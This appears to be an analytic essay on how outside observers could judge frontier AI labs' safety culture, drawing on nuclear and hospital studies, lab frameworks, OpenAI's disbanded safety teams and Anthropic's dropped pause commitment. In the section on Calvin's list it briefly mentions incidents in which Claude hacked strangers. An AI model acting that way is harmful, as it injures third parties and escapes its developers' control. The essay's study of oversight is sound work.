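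Announcing each assessment before it starts, as Apollo and Transluce did, reduces this problem because readers will notice if a report never appears. The authors also worry that labs that agree to voluntary assessments take on legal risks that other labs avoid. Unless governments require access everywhere, the least careful companies have the strongest reason to refuse it.

### Whether safety culture is part of the job

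None of OpenAI's four assignments directly covered whether managers listen to bad news, and neither did METR's autumn study at Anthropic. Amodei's pledge was broader because it included having evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and the Forum's letter includes operational practices. Charnock and colleagues come closest to addressing culture by recommending checks on whether staff escalate and review monitoring alerts appropriately.

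Charnock and colleagues also warn companies that employees may tell on-site reviewers about concerns they have not raised with management. They present this as a risk to confidential information, but those concerns would be among the most valuable things someone studying safety culture could learn. An evaluator who hears the same unreported worry from five people has found a problem with how the company handles bad news, even if the worry is mistaken.

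Some claims about a lab's culture are specific enough to check, though technical specialists might object that culture is too vague to assess. If a lab says that any researcher can delay a launch, an evaluator can ask how many have tried, and what happened to them and to the launch. Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that technical evaluation lacks settled methods too, and that companies do not make standardized claims that outsiders can cleanly verify.

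An ethnographer on the team could follow a few alerts from when they appeared until somebody closed them. The system's records would show that an engineer marked an alert as harmless after two days. An ethnographer who attended the discussions might learn that the engineer had investigated it thoroughly, or that a manager had said the launch could not wait. Over several months, the ethnographer could also notice when people stopped discussing a kind of alert that had once worried them, the change that the inspectors at Davis-Besse needed to catch.

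The ethnographer could also record how the lab treats the evaluators, including how long the lab takes to answer their requests, whether employees check with a manager before speaking to them, and whether their access shrinks after an unwelcome finding. The ethnographer should observe the evaluators' own meetings too. Beim learned about deference at the New York Fed by interviewing its staff, and METR or Apollo could similarly let an outsider ask their employees which criticisms they had softened and why.

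An ethnographer would need different terms from those OpenAI gave Apollo. If a company must confirm what employees say before anyone can publish it, an ethnographer could report little of interest. A better rule might let the ethnographer publish patterns that several employees described independently, without naming the employees, and let the company remove technical secrets. The board's safety committee could receive a fuller version that still protected the employees' identities.

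Adding an ethnographer could also make the evaluators' technical work harder. Engineers who willingly explain a monitoring system may become guarded if they think a colleague of the evaluators is taking notes on their behaviour. The team would have to tell staff who was studying what and let them decline to take part. Segarra's secret recordings captured conversations that her colleagues probably would not have had if they had known she was recording. But a lab would be unlikely to readmit an evaluator who secretly recorded its staff, and employees would have good reason to distrust the next evaluator.

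## Which signs of safety culture predict safety

An ethnographer working alongside evaluators would soon collect more observations than anyone could use and would need to know which ones relate to danger. In other industries, researchers have compared a few signs of safety culture with shutdowns, errors and injuries. No comparable study of frontier AI labs seems to exist. There are too few labs for a statistical comparison, and outsiders hear about only some of their accidents.

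### What staff surveys predict

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, compared a staff survey with the operating records of American nuclear plants. The survey went to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site in the summer of 2010, and 2,876 people from 63 sites (97% of all sites) gave usable answers. They rated 110 statements from 1 to 7, including one on whether nuclear safety took priority over production goals. The researchers later dropped 50 statements, partly because of how people had answered them, and based the scores on the other 60. Strictly speaking, the answers measure safety climate, although the paper calls it safety culture.

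Plants with higher survey scores had fewer unplanned emergency shutdowns that year, with a correlation of −0.37. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means better scores went with fewer problems. The overall score's statistically significant correlations with measures of performance ranged from −0.26 to −0.45. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, so the survey accounted for roughly 7% to 20% of the differences between plants on those measures. Of the paper's 22 comparisons with the overall score, covering 11 measures in each of two years, 13 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

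It is less clear what caused what, since staff at a plant that keeps shutting down may give it low marks for that reason. The overall score predicted the next year's records about as well, which helps a little, but a plant with problems in 2010 probably still had some of them in 2011. The overall score was not significantly linked to the rate of workplace injuries in either year. Someone who judged these plants by their injury records, as BP's visiting managers judged the Deepwater Horizon, would have missed what the survey detected.

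Some questions were much more informative than others. Almost everyone agreed that they were personally responsible for raising safety concerns (the average was 6.54 out of 7), and these answers had little connection with how most plants performed. Questions about whether colleagues promptly noticed and reported problems were among the most informative. So a reporter at an AI lab would probably learn more by asking employees what their team did about the last worrying test result than by asking how seriously they take safety.

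Plants with a weaker questioning attitude also had more people taking complaints to the regulator, both that year (−0.41) and the next (−0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggested that staff take concerns outside the company when they lose confidence in its procedures. Leaks and open letters from an AI lab may have a similar cause. But a lab without leaks deserves less credit than a plant without complaints, because nuclear workers have an official channel, while AI employees often risk their jobs by speaking out.

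Ratings of safety culture also depend on who is asked. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always had a more positive view of safety culture than the people doing the work. A profile based on interviews with executives will probably have the same bias. Morrow and colleagues wrote that no established threshold separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one.

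Studies of other industries also link a better safety climate to fewer accidents and injuries. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) pooled the results of earlier workplace safety studies in a meta-analysis. Morrow and colleagues report that the average correlation in that analysis between an organization's safety climate and its accidents and injuries was −0.39 across six studies, after a correction for unreliable measurement. A later meta-analysis found −0.24 across 11 studies of injury rates. The first figure implies that climate accounts for about 15% of the variation, and the second about 6%.

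Many of the studies that Christian and colleagues collected asked the same workers about climate and accidents at the same time, so people who had been hurt may have rated their employers' safety climate lower as a result. This probably doesn't explain the whole link between climate and accidents. Morrow and colleagues also cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke, in which the correlation was stronger in six studies that recorded accidents after the survey (0.35) than in 25 that looked back at earlier ones (0.22).

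These surveys mostly covered workers who could be hurt themselves, such as miners and builders. An AI researcher whose model helps a stranger build a weapon may never be in danger, and so has less personal reason to notice slipping standards. A good survey of an AI lab would still be worth having, but nobody knows whether it would predict accidents as well as surveys of mines do.

### Why better hospital units reported more errors

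Accident records can also mislead. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus and colleagues, 2010) cites an American government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, because employees fear discipline or losing a bonus. A company whose staff are afraid to report injuries can therefore look safer than one whose staff report them freely.

Amy Edmondson came across this problem by accident while studying eight hospital units for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer medication errors, but detected errors were more common where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

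Edmondson then had a second researcher interview the staff and watch them work, without telling the researcher what she had found or suspected. Nurses in the two units with the highest error counts described a mistake as something "natural and normal to document". A nurse in another unit recalled being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad" after a mistake, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. Nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with the staff.

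Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. She thought willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. A unit that makes fewer errors can therefore appear less safe. If one hypothetical unit makes 100 errors and reports 60, while another makes 200 and reports 20, the first reports three times as many errors despite making half as many.

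Eight units are very few, and nobody knew how many errors each had actually made. The study shows that the better-led units' higher error counts were poor evidence that they were more dangerous, but it does not show that they were safer. The units may also have differed in ways other than leadership. Some nurses in the two units that reported the most errors said they were never afraid to speak up because the drugs they handled were so toxic, so the drugs may have encouraged reporting as much as the managers did.

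An evaluator at an AI lab could separate the two influences better than Edmondson could, because software records much of what AI agents do. The evaluator could pick transcripts at random, find 50 incidents in them, and check how many the staff had already logged. A lab that had logged 45 almost certainly has better reporting than one that had logged five, regardless of which lab has logged more incidents overall. Without such a check, nobody should think better of a lab for a low incident count, or much worse of it for a high one.

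### What a written safety policy can prove

Frontier labs publish frameworks that describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. On risk culture, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower.

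Stelling and colleagues scored what those eight companies had written down, and warned that documented commitments may not match practice, so the scores don't show that the companies have weak safety cultures. A lab's framework could omit the frank arguments that precede every launch, or include an admirable paragraph copied from a competitor. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could raise their scores considerably just by writing more.

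A policy is more useful as a standard for judging later behaviour. If a company states in advance which test result would stop a launch, an observer can check whether it stopped. Many frameworks say only that the company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", which no conduct could clearly violate. Such vagueness is only weak evidence of carelessness, because even a careful company has a legal reason to promise little. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

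Omissions can also be informative. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive with particular responsibility for risk. A company with such an executive would have little reason to hide it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on past disasters to warn against "symbolic compliance", in which people carry out risk management as an end in itself. An observer can test for this by asking when a procedure last changed a decision. If a lab has held 40 pre-launch reviews and none changed a launch, the models may all have been safe, but the reviews are not evidence that the lab would stop the launch of an unsafe one.

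### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman AI, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years, but the team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. This fits what Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said when he resigned.

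Computing power is worth checking because every team at a lab wants more of it and software usually records who used it. But this promise was loosely worded. It set no yearly amount, so OpenAI could have planned to provide most of it later. It was also a share of what the company had in 2023, so if OpenAI's supply later grew fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4% of the total. Goldman reported that similar work continued on other teams, and that work presumably used some computing power too.

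On balance this is moderately unfavourable evidence, and the figures could strengthen or weaken it if OpenAI published them. Looking only for broken promises would miss labs that made none, so an observer should ask every lab how much computing power its safety researchers requested and received.

The evidence about OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, is weaker. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), saying it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

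Neither side disputes that senior people in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk. The Next Web noted that this puts the analysis closer to the engineers who can act on it. It also means that no single team may see all the risks, and that people assessing a danger may work for someone who wants to ship the product. A careful company could choose either this arrangement or a single dedicated team.

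Early that August, OpenAI slowed the development of its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. The slowdown is better evidence than the organization chart, and it favours OpenAI. The company has not said who made the decision. An observer should find out whether the person responsible for cyber risk could have insisted on the slowdown if the product's managers had objected.

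The Next Web also counted Preparedness as the third safety group that OpenAI had disbanded. Three disbanded groups are more worrying than one, but fast-growing companies reorganize often. It would help to know whether OpenAI's safety teams have been shorter-lived than its product teams.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the conditions under which it will develop and release frontier models. Until February 2026, the company had committed to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. The third version removed that commitment. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company had released one first. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do.

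Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A reasonable argument for it is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Anthropic also credits the old policy with some successes, such as stronger safeguards and the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote. But the argument about rivals applied just as much when Anthropic made the promise, and the company had received credit for it.

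A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The objection is largely right and applies to every lab's voluntary framework. Such a promise still has some force because breaking it openly is embarrassing, as it was for Anthropic. But the episode suggests that the embarrassment was milder than many people had assumed, so observers should put less weight on similar promises from any company.

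The timing of a rule change would reveal more than the change itself. A lab that rewrites a rule years before it matters may have learned something, but one that rewrites it when a model is about to cross the threshold it sets has shown that safety is not its first priority. Internal records of the models in training at the time would help tell these cases apart. Anthropic later did more than its new policy required when it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, though it could end that pause whenever it chose.

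### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, each listed the acts that they thought revealed Anthropic's priorities. Calvin was unhappy with how Anthropic had responded to criticism of a leaked draft of a federal AI bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied on 21 October.

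Four of Calvin's nine items concerned growth: a team designing custom chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending to speed up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Two concerned policies, the dropped commitment and a weaker "compliance framework" with no binding rules on models used only inside the company. The other three were the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, which had blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude hacked strangers.

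Amodei answered with nine acts that he said had been commercially costly and good for safety:

- supporting SB 53
- strict biological safeguards
- delaying the Mythos models
- an essay calling for regulation
- the dispute with the Pentagon
- support for export controls
- refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control
- detailed reports on its models
- giving 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund.

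He called Calvin's first four items ordinary business and accepted that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better.

The delay of Mythos is probably the best evidence on Amodei's list. He said Anthropic had the models in February but did not release them generally until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready, and that this probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. A lab with weak safety culture would have found that hard to do. But the estimate is Amodei's own, and a small group of partners could use the models in the meantime. Mowshowitz agreed that the acts on the list were sacrifices but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. An observer would want to see the original release date, the test results that changed it, and whether Anthropic had enough computing power to launch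 earlier.

The biological safeguards are easier to check, because anyone with an account can see what Claude refuses. Amodei said biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against Claude. The company puts up with this every day, so the safeguards are good evidence for as long as they last.

Other signs cost a lot of money but show little about safety. A gift of 5% of Anthropic's shares would be worth about $50 billion at the valuation of about $1 trillion it had by November, but a rich and careless company could afford the same gift. The dispute with the Pentagon also looks expensive. According to longform.social, the defence secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic evidently will give up business for a principle, but the dispute was about how customers use Claude, so it doesn't show whether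 managers listen to worried staff.

Some acts may have helped the company. Export controls, for example, also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which required little change from Anthropic because it already had one, although endorsing the bill carried some political risk. Amodei's essay argued that the government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026), but it was mostly words rather than action.

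The leaked draft bill can be used to test the essay because it is better evidence of what Anthropic would accept. The company shared it with only a few congressional offices and did not choose to publish it. Calvin thought the bill would make blocking a model extremely difficult. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency while guarding against abuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this reply inadequate.

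Calvin's items about growth are broadly accurate. Anthropic confirmed its chip plan in August (SiliconANGLE, *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip*, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year went on serving customers. But R&D includes safety research, and any company competing at the frontier would probably have a similar budget. These facts matter to someone who thinks nobody should be racing, but they do little to show whether Anthropic is more or less careful than its rivals.

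The letter to Congress is more revealing because it shows how the company described its own failure to people who could regulate it. The letter and the dropped commitment are the strongest evidence on Calvin's list. Comparing the two lists of nine items doesn't settle the question, because each man chose his own examples. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a critical statement with many prominent signatories, but it adds little evidence because most of them were judging the same public acts. A fairer test would choose the decisions by a rule, such as the last five major releases at every frontier lab.

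### Ten signs compared

How a company treats people who object may be the most important sign, but the evidence is mainly case histories. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) names Davis-Besse and the Millstone plant in Connecticut as places where managers ignored or punished workers' concerns and severe safety problems followed. Both are known failures, so they cannot show how often plants that silence workers avoid trouble. Still, there is clear reason to expect a connection, because managers cannot act on warnings that workers are afraid to give. Kroll and colleagues recommend that organizations accept "curmudgeons", people who habitually criticize, and give them incentives.

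The weights in the table are judgements. They combine the evidence from other industries with how easily a careless lab could produce each sign.

| Sign | Can the host stage it? | Tested against outcomes? | What an observer must see | Weight (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious or thoughtful staff | Yes, by choosing whom visitors meet | No | Staff picked at random, including people who sell products | Very low |
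| Leaders' talk about safety | Easily | No | Someone using the leader's words to win an argument for delay | Very low |
| Written safety policy | Easily | No | Specific limits, a named decision-maker and every past version | Low, but useful for checking later conduct |
| Staff survey | Partly, through coaching or timing | Yes, with modest correlations in several industries | Anonymous answers from a random sample, with managers' shown separately | Moderate |
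| Number of incident reports | Yes, in either direction | One small hospital study, which shows that the count can mislead | The share of independently discovered incidents that staff had logged | Very low alone, fairly high with the check |
| Safety team's size and place in the company | Yes | No | A case in which the team overruled a product manager | Low |
| Computing power for safety research | Promises are easy to stage, but actual use is hard | No | Usage logs, compared with requests and promises | Moderate |
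| Launches delayed | Partly, by announcing early dates | No | The original schedule, the test result and what changed before release | Moderate, or high if the delay was expensive |
| Objections upheld | One is easy to find, but a whole record is hard to fake | No | The full list, with cases picked at random | High |
| Treatment of dissenters | Hard to stage for years | Only in case histories | Objectors' pay, duties and promotions two years later, compared with colleagues' | High |

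The outside survey has the most statistical support but gets only a moderate rating, because a lab's managers could learn which answers score well and encourage staff to give them. The two signs given the most weight have little statistical support, but managers would find it much harder to fake a record of years of decisions and careers. Someone who trusts only tested measures could reasonably put the survey first.

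### Whether anyone can read a culture from signs

The sociologist Susan Silbey has challenged the idea behind any such table. In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), she criticized treating safety culture as something managers can install and experts can measure, usually from the attitudes of individual workers. She argued that culture emerges from what people do together, that nobody fully controls it, and that groups within an organization have different interests and unequal power. Blaming an accident on culture can therefore draw attention away from the executives who set the schedule and towards the people with the least authority.

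Edmondson's study partly supports her, because the error counts made sense only after someone had spent time with the nurses. In a review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American government laboratory PNNL also called for more attention to how organizations create and maintain their safety cultures, and to how a culture's traits affect one another.

An observer can accept much of this and still use the signs. The record of what happened to 20 objections is informative even if culture is not a single thing that anyone can measure, and it shows who had the power to overrule whom. The idea of a shared culture also has some support. In the nuclear survey, answers varied more between plants than chance differences among employees would explain, and the differences were related to how the plants ran.

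Silbey is more clearly right to doubt that an organization can install a safety culture. Plants with high scores had fewer shutdowns, but it doesn't follow that a plant could prevent shutdowns by raising its score. If an AI lab set itself a quota of delayed launches, it would meet the quota, and delays would no longer be a useful sign of safety. Silbey also points out that groups within an organization differ. A lab may have a biology team that stops for every warning and a cybersecurity team that rarely does, so an observer should report on each team separately instead of giving the whole company one grade.
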